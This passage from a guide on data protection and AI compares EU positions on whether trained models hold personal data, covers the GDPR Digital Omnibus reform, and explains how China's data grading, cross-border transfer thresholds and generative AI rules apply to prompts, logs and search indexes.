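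The argument about fragments would also imply that ordinary computer files contain no names, since every file stores a name as numbers that mean nothing one at a time. The test should be whether the name can be recovered, and training text sometimes can be, as the extraction of whole books has shown. The argument about effort is better, but it is weakest for the company in this example. Its staff hold the training emails and can query the model as often as they like, and a colleague who knows Jana could recognise her diagnosis in an answer without any data set.

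The EDPB took a different view in December 2024, after the Irish authority asked for a common position. Information from training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Authorities have to judge case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that somebody extracts that person's data directly from the model
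- that somebody obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident

The words "for every person" make this test much stricter than a limit on the average leak rate. If a model trained on 3,000 employees' records readily reveals facts about three of them, it fails the test even though the average is only 0.1%. The EDPB sets no figure for "insignificant".

Authorities may accept less testing for an internal model than for a public one because fewer people can attack it, but they must also consider what would happen if the model leaked. An output filter helps prevent people from obtaining personal data through queries, but it may do nothing to prevent extraction directly from the model. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Differential privacy and leaving personal data out of training both support a claim of anonymity. A company that can't document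 that claim may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

The two positions lead to different duties:

| Question | Hamburg authority, 2024 | EDPB, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model contain personal data? | No | Sometimes, depending on the model |
| Can Jana's rights reach the model? | No, only its inputs and outputs | Possibly, if the model is not anonymous |
| Does unlawful training affect later use? | No | It may, unless the model is anonymous |
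| What should a company check before using another developer's model? | Nothing about the training | Where the data came from, and whether an authority or court has found a violation |

The EDPB also says that an authority may order a developer to erase unlawfully used data, the whole training set or even the model, if that is proportionate, though retraining may be enough. This gives the company another reason to keep personnel files out of fine-tuning, since one complaint could lead to the loss of the model. Although the EDPB's opinion doesn't bind courts, it guides the authorities, so a company that relied on the Hamburg paper today would be taking a considerable risk.

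Other German authorities are closer to the EDPB's position. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the Baden-Württemberg authority believes that a person may be identifiable from numerically coded data, so a provider must assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation in July 2025 on the premise that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim.

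A third answer, from the law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), is that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the answers. This fits the later reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* rather well. The same weights could be anonymous for a stranger and personal data for Jana's employer. Compliance would be awkward, though, because the model's status would change whenever the company gave another group access.

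### Fines and court rulings

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI challenged the fine, so the decision shows how the authority interprets the GDPR but should not be read as settled law.

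Courts have not always been as strict. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting in a summary assessment that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Meta had given users notice and a way to object, unlike an employer that quietly trains on staff prompts.

In November 2025, a Munich court held in a copyright case that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics and that this amounted to copying. Copyright law has its own tests, and the ruling was open to appeal. Still, the ruling is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a model stores only relations between fragments.

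### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law that would amend both the GDPR and the AI Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave the AI Act part its final approval in June. The GDPR part is still in the legislative process.

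The Commission wanted the GDPR to define personal data relatively, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person. It also wanted a new Article 88c to confirm legitimate interests as a basis for AI. The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the definition in February 2026. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes them as saying that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

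The member states, negotiating in the Council, dropped the new definition and, for a while, the article on AI, Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the April draft as a clear rejection of that article. In June, Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that little simplification was left.

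The position that the member states agreed on 21 October keeps the present definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. It also brings back the article on AI, as Article 88bis, but accounts of that article differ. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes it as allowing a company to train on personal data where it has a legitimate interest, subject to a right to object. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would in effect presume a legitimate interest for anything done "in the context of AI", and that the listed safeguards already apply. If noyb is right, the balancing step would protect people like Jana much less than it does now.

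Employees could also lose some of their ways of finding out. *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org's page on the reform, summarises a European Trade Union Institute study concluding that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Until a new law takes effect, the present GDPR applies in full. Even on noyb's reading, Article 88bis would provide a legal basis for the prompt about Jana but would not lift the separate ban on using her diagnosis. But the Council wants to loosen that ban for training AI models, with new safeguards, so the reform may matter first for the company's prompt logs.

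## What do China's data grading rules require of model traffic?

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, like the GDPR, protects the people whom data describes, but China also grades data by the harm that a leak could do to the country. A company that works in China therefore has to apply this scale as well as its own tiers, and the same prompt can rank differently on the two.

### Three grades set by the state

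The grading system comes from Article 21 of the Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021. In DigiChina's English version, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), the article requires the state to protect data according to its importance for economic and social development. The state must also consider the danger to national security, the public interest, or the rights of individuals and organisations if somebody alters, destroys, leaks or misuses the data. Regions and government departments draw up catalogues of important data. Stricter rules apply to core data, which is data that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests.

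The national standard GB/T 43697-2024, in force since October 2024, explains how to grade data. It is a recommended standard, but regulators base the rules for their own sectors on it. Code of China's *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading* (2024) gives the definitions in English and calls important data "key data". Important data is data that concerns a specific field, group or region, or reaches a certain precision and scale, and whose leak could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. Core data is important data of high coverage, precision, scale or depth whose misuse could directly affect political security. Everything else is general data. The standard does not cover state secrets or military data.

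To grade a file, a company asks whom a leak would harm and how badly. The standard answers with a table, which the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC has translated in CISTEC's *中国の推奨性国家標準《データ安全技術―データの分類と等級区分の規則》と重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024):

| Who or what suffers | Particularly serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| The economy | Core | Important | General |
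| Social order | Core | Important | General |
| The public interest | Core | Important | General |
| Organisations or individuals | General | General | General |

If a leak would do several kinds of harm, the data gets the highest grade that any of them would lead to. Under the national table, data whose leak would harm only one company is graded "general", even if the leak could bankrupt that company. A draft for the financial sector, whose tables appear in GLO's *《金融信息服务数据分类分级指南（征求意见稿）》中的附表及附录*, gives facing bankruptcy as an example of particularly serious harm to an organisation. Under a note to the national table, however, harm to a very large number of people or organisations may count as harm to the economy, social order, the public interest or national security.

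### The closure memo on the state's scale

If the plant that will close is in China, an early leak of the memo could start a strike there. The financial draft treats disruption of one organisation's production as general harm to social order, so on that reading the memo is general data, even though the company rates it restricted.

The answer could differ for a much larger employer. Annex G of the national standard lists factors that point to important data, including unpublished statistics and the trade secrets of key enterprises, where these reflect the state of a key sector or could trigger collective action. A plan to lay off 40,000 people at a province's main steelworks might qualify as important data, while a plan to lay off 40 people probably would not.

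Several other factors in CISTEC's translation could turn up in a single prompt:

- source code, circuit layouts or test data for products under export control
- construction drawings and security arrangements of railways, pipelines and important factories
- system configurations of critical infrastructure that an attacker could use
- serious software vulnerabilities that nobody has published
- customer lists of government bodies and military suppliers

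An engineer who pastes a configuration file into a coding assistant may therefore be sending important data, even if the file has no personal data and no label. A password detector might catch the file, but only because it contains a password.

The two scales can disagree in both directions. The company tiers below are ones that an owner might plausibly choose:

| Information | Company's tier | State's grade |
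|---|---|---|
| Memo on closing a plant with 40 jobs | Restricted | General |
| Price list for next year | Confidential | General |
| Names and phone numbers of 12 million users of a financial information service | Confidential | Important |
| Estimates of a province's industrial output, more precise than the official figures | Internal | Possibly important |

Alibaba Cloud's *Mapping between data classification and categorization templates and new national standards* (2025) shows how a company's tiers can all fall within the state's lowest grade. The company's data security product has four levels, from city names at the bottom to fingerprints and genes at the top. It maps all four to Annex H of the national standard, which subdivides general data, the lowest grade. A file that a customer marks "core confidential" in this product could therefore still count as general data under the national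 standard.

The scales also differ in who decides the final grade. The chief operating officer can lower the memo's tier because the risk is the company's own. For important data, the company identifies and reports what it holds, but the authorities decide what enters the catalogue, so an owner who thinks the grade is too high cannot simply change the label.

A company should therefore keep the state's grade as a separate label instead of converting it into a tier. If "important" became "restricted", the rule that lets restricted text go to an approved foreign API with zero retention would also let important data go there. Zero retention doesn't matter under an export rule, because the data has already left the country when the request arrives.

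### Summaries, statistics and other derived data

Annex I of the national standard covers derived data, and Code of China lists it as informative, so its guidance is not binding. *《信息安全技术 网络数据分类分级要求》（征求意见稿）要点解读* (段, 蔡 and 胡, 2022) describes an earlier version of this guidance, from the September 2022 draft. Under that draft, a company grading derived data starts from the grade of the original data, on the principle of choosing the higher and stricter option, and then adjusts the grade for the effects of processing.

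The draft does not mention text from a language model. The last column gives examples of generated text that resembles each kind of derived data.

| Derived data | Adjustment in the 2022 draft | Comparable generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Masked data | Down | A summary of a complaint, without the customer's name or address |
| Tags | Down | The label "frequent traveller" for a customer |
| Merged data that identifies people less | Down | A paragraph on what 200 complaints have in common |
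| Statistics on the traits or movements of large groups | Up | An account of where 3 million drivers go at weekends |
| Merged data from the analysis of many kinds of data in bulk | Up | A report that combines the output, power use and stocks of every factory in a province |

The draft starts with the same rule as label propagation, where output takes the highest tier of its inputs. Unlike label propagation, it then allows the output to be graded lower or higher than its inputs. Raising the grade matters more for language models, because it can account for a sensitive conclusion that the model has drawn from general inputs.

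A short generated summary should keep its source's grade, rather than move to the first row, if it repeats the one sentence that made the source sensitive. Masking has to hide the person's identity, not just the name. A text whose grade is adjusted upward still has to meet the table's test of harm before it counts as important data.

The standard uses the term "depth" for what processing adds. 农业农村部's *农业农村数据分类分级指南* (2026), a June 2026 draft for farm data from China's agriculture ministry, defines depth as how far processed data reveals hidden information or detail from several angles. One of its examples is the relation between soil quality and yield. A model that works out this relation from thousands of plot records has added depth, though every number in its answer came from the records. Under the draft, officials would also grade data both item by item and as a merged whole.

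Depth is hard to assess automatically because software can detect that an answer drew on 40 files but cannot easily tell whether the answer merely lists them or reveals something that is in none of them. A workable rule would require human review only for summaries that combine data from many sites, regions or customers, and would give all others the highest grade among their sources.

### Four grades for financial information

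The most detailed sector rules so far cover financial information services, such as market data terminals, research platforms and portfolio tools. Regulators published a draft in January 2026. USITO's *CAC Released Guidelines for Data Categorization and Classification in Financial Information Services* reports that six agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the final version on 13 June.

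In *从原则到细则*, 段, 权 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, compare the two versions and report that the method barely changed. Both versions split general data into two grades, sensitive and ordinary, which makes four grades in all. General data is sensitive if the harm to a person or an organisation would be serious or worse, or if there would be general harm to the economy, social order or the public interest. Otherwise it is ordinary. The closure memo would be sensitive on this scale if it belonged to a financial information company.

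A dataset can take the highest grade of any item in it, the same high-water mark that US agencies use. The number of people in it can also raise the grade:

| Dataset | Important data from |
|---|---|
| Basic details of individual users, such as names and phone numbers | 10 million people |
| Individual users' transactions and holdings | 1 million people |
| Individual users' faces, fingerprints and other biometrics | 100,000 people |
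| Basic details of institutional users | 1 million institutions |
| Institutional users' transactions | 100,000 institutions |

The January draft also automatically classified the largest datasets as core data, such as the basic details of 100 million people. The final version drops those thresholds, but such a dataset can still be core data if the potential harm is grave enough. Institutional transactions are important data at any volume if a leak could directly affect national security.

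The test for market and industry data is a comparison with official statistics. Data on commodities or an industry may be important if it describes a whole province or more and its coverage, time span or precision exceeds what the authorities have ever published. The same test applies to research reports, but the final version gives the lowest grade to reports published by licensed financial institutions. 段 and colleagues warn that further processing and merging could make such material subject to the test again.

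A model can produce sensitive text from public inputs. For example, an analyst might ask an assistant to estimate monthly copper stocks in one province by combining 30 published broker reports with prices from local trading websites. Every input may be general data, but if the estimate is more precise than any official figure, it may be important data, two grades higher. A detector for personal data would not flag it. Software would need a record of what the statistics office has published to catch it, so people who write such reports are better placed to notice.

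The guidelines don't set protective measures for each grade, so companies have to write their own handling rules. This keeps classification separate from protection, as the 2023 NIST draft also advises. Companies must report their important data to the regulator and report again after a major change, such as a 30% change in the number of items or the volume stored. An assistant's search index could change that much in a few weeks if the company keeps adding files to it.

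Linklaters' *New guidance on classifying data and identifying important data* (2026), written about the January draft, suggests that the examples could also guide companies in other sectors. That is reasonable for the reasoning about scale and precision, but the numbers are not binding outside the sector.

### Ten million people, one prompt at a time

Suppose a portfolio service has 12 million users, and its support assistant handles 50,000 prompts a day, each showing one user's holdings. DLP that examines each prompt separately detects only one person's data, which counts as sensitive general data. No single prompt comes near a threshold, because names and phone numbers for 10 million people, at 15 tokens per person, would take 150 million tokens.

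The grade therefore belongs to the collection:

grade of dataset = max(highest grade of any item, grade for the number of people).

The second term is what an ordinary high-water mark leaves out. It also requires the company to count distinct people, because the same user may write in several times. If each prompt comes from a random user among *N*, the expected number of different people after *n* prompts is about

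people = *N*(1 − e^(−*n*/*N*)).

With 12 million users, the log would hold the transactions of a million people after about 1.04 million prompts, on the 21st day. It would then cross the threshold for important data, even though that day's prompts looked just like those on the first day. With real users, the log would take longer to reach the threshold, because a few of them write in far more often than the rest.

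The retention period determines whether the log crosses the threshold. A log deleted after 30 days would contain data on about 1.4 million people, and one deleted after 14 days about 680,000. The shorter period keeps the log below the threshold, and the company loses only some ability to investigate old incidents. Splitting the log into 30 daily files would be a weak defence, because the guidelines do not specify whether a prompt log is one dataset or many, and the harm from a leak depends on what a thief could take together.

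The company can count people without keeping their prompts. The gateway could store a keyed hash of each account number, much as exact matching stores hashes of real records, and count the distinct hashes. This count would still miss people whom a user mentions only by name or description.

The same count applies to the search index. If the assistant can retrieve from all 12 million customer files, the index is important data from the day the company builds it, even if nobody ever queries it. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, also require anyone in any sector who handles the personal information of more than 10 million people to appoint a person and a department responsible for data security, as handlers of important data must.

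### When staff in China use a model abroad

Sending a prompt from China to a model on a foreign server counts as exporting data, and so does letting someone abroad read data stored in China. If an employee at a German headquarters asks an assistant about the Chinese plant and receives passages from an index in Shanghai, this is also an export, even though nobody in China sent a prompt.

Article 31 of the Data Security Law requires special controls on exports of important data. For most companies, the details are in the CAC's cross-border rules of March 2024. These offer three routes: a security assessment by the CAC, a standard contract with the foreign recipient that the company files with the authorities, or certification by an approved body. The totals for personal information run from 1 January each year:

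| What the company sends abroad | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information of more than 1 million people | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
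| Ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules and generally need an assessment for any personal information. Sensitive personal information includes data about health, biometrics, religion, financial accounts, and children under 14.

The fifth row has no minimum number of people, so a single prompt about one colleague's depression, which a company might place in its internal tier, can require a standard contract if the model is abroad. For ordinary business contacts, the same duty starts at 100,000 people. A DLP rule for China can therefore handle some cases one prompt at a time, by blocking health data sent to foreign models, but needs a running count of people for others.

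These totals cover data sent abroad since January, so deleting logs does not reduce them. If the portfolio service used a foreign model and its prompts included financial account details, it would pass the 10,000-person threshold on the first day, so it would need the assessment before switching the assistant on.

The 2024 rules exempt several kinds of transfer from all three routes:

- business data from trade, transport, research or manufacturing that contains no personal information and no important data
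- personal information that came from abroad and leaves again after processing, without any Chinese data added
- data needed for a contract with the person, such as a hotel booking
- employees' data needed for managing staff across borders, under lawful workplace rules or a collective agreement
- emergencies that threaten life, health or property

Exempt transfers do not count towards the totals. The exemption for staff data would probably let the Chinese plant send the 40 names to headquarters to arrange severance. Whether it covers the assistant that headquarters uses is less clear, because the transfer has to be necessary and a person could do the same work without a foreign model. For 40 names without sensitive details, it does not matter whether the exemption applies, since the number is far below 100,000. The Personal Information Protection Law still requires notice to the employees,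 an assessment of the effects on them, and separate consent where consent is the legal basis.

Companies have less guessing to do about important data than the definition suggests. Under both the 2024 rules and the 2025 regulations, a company need not apply for an assessment of data as important unless an authority has told it, or announced publicly, that the data is important. It must still identify and report what it holds. The exemption protects a company that sends an ambiguous production report to a foreign model, until a catalogue names that kind of report.

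Free trade zones can publish their own lists, and data outside a list needs none of the three routes. Beijing's list, 北京市政府's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025), applies to companies in the city's zones. Its important data for the car industry includes images, locations and traffic flows that could reveal sensitive sites once collected and analysed, so the list regulates aggregation directly. For example, a month of routes from 5,000 cars may show where a military site is, even though one car's route reveals little. A company that sends route records to a foreign model for debugging would have to assess the month's records together, rather than only the trip in a single prompt.

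Removing names does not reliably exempt a prompt from these rules. *数据匿名化处理技术要求*, a draft Beijing standard on anonymisation from 北京市政务服务和数据管理局, excludes unstructured data, so a company could use its methods for a customer table but could not cite it to show that a free-text prompt is anonymous.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in DigiChina's translation, forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. A subsidiary that keeps its prompt log in Shanghai would need that approval before obeying an American order like the one for OpenAI's logs. The article's wording does not clearly cover a log kept in the United States, and the American order would apply to it as usual. The company has to choose the log's location before a dispute begins.

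The simplest solution is to run the model inside China, such as an open-weight model on the company's own servers there. This avoids exporting the data, but some duties remain. Under the 2025 regulations, a company that gives important data to another firm for processing must first assess the risk and sign a contract, then check that the recipient complies with it. The company must also keep records of the transfer for at least three years. These can be metadata, so it does not have to keep the prompts.

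### Rules for public services and for government models

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. They cover a chatbot on the company's Chinese website but not an assistant that only employees use. Providers in scope may not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep prompts that identify the user, or unlawfully share users' prompts with others. They must also handle requests to see, correct or delete personal information. The CAC can arrange to have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

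These duties protect the user, much as the GDPR does, and apply whatever the data's grade. A question about train times gets the same protection against unlawful sharing as a trade secret.

China's national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It mainly covers the safety of training data and answers, but providers are also expected to give users a way to keep their input out of training. The 2025 regulations separately require generative AI providers to secure their training data. A company that fine-tunes a public chatbot on its own prompt logs therefore has to consider its users' choices about training and the grade of the logs.

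Government bodies have stricter instructions. In October 2025 the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency, issued guidelines for government use of large models. Officials must keep state secrets, work secrets (internal government information below the level of a state secret) and sensitive information out of models not approved for secrets. The guidelines also warn that collecting and linking sensitive data can itself reveal secrets.

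That warning is in tension with another part of the same document, which asks counties in principle to reuse the models and computing power of higher levels of government. Sharing saves money and avoids hundreds of small, badly secured systems. But it also puts many offices' prompts in one place, where someone reading the log could connect a county's land purchase with a city's road plan. A shared model with a separate log and search index for each office would keep most of the savings.

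### Enforcement in 2026

Under Article 45 of the Data Security Law, authorities can fine an organisation 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for neglecting its basic security duties, and up to 2 million yuan if it refuses to correct the fault or causes a large leak. They can fine it up to 10 million yuan for violating the rules on core data in a way that endangers national interests. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised that law's top fine to 10 million yuan.

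Actual penalties can be much smaller. Securities Times journalist 霍 (2026) reports in *分类分级指南来了 银行业迎数据安全合规大考* that in May 2026 a regulator disclosed a fine of 500,000 yuan for a branch of the Agricultural Bank of China in the city of Mishan. The branch had committed two violations, one of which was leaking customer information, and two managers received warnings. 霍 also writes that bank employees looking up and selling customer data is a persistent problem, and that many smaller banks still classify their data crudely.

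In the best-known export case, Chinese authorities announced in September 2025 that they had penalized Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' personal information to headquarters in France without using any of the three routes. Neither case involved a language model, but a company that sent customer records to a foreign assistant without a required assessment, contract or certificate would be making the same mistake as Dior, and the gateway's log would record each transfer.
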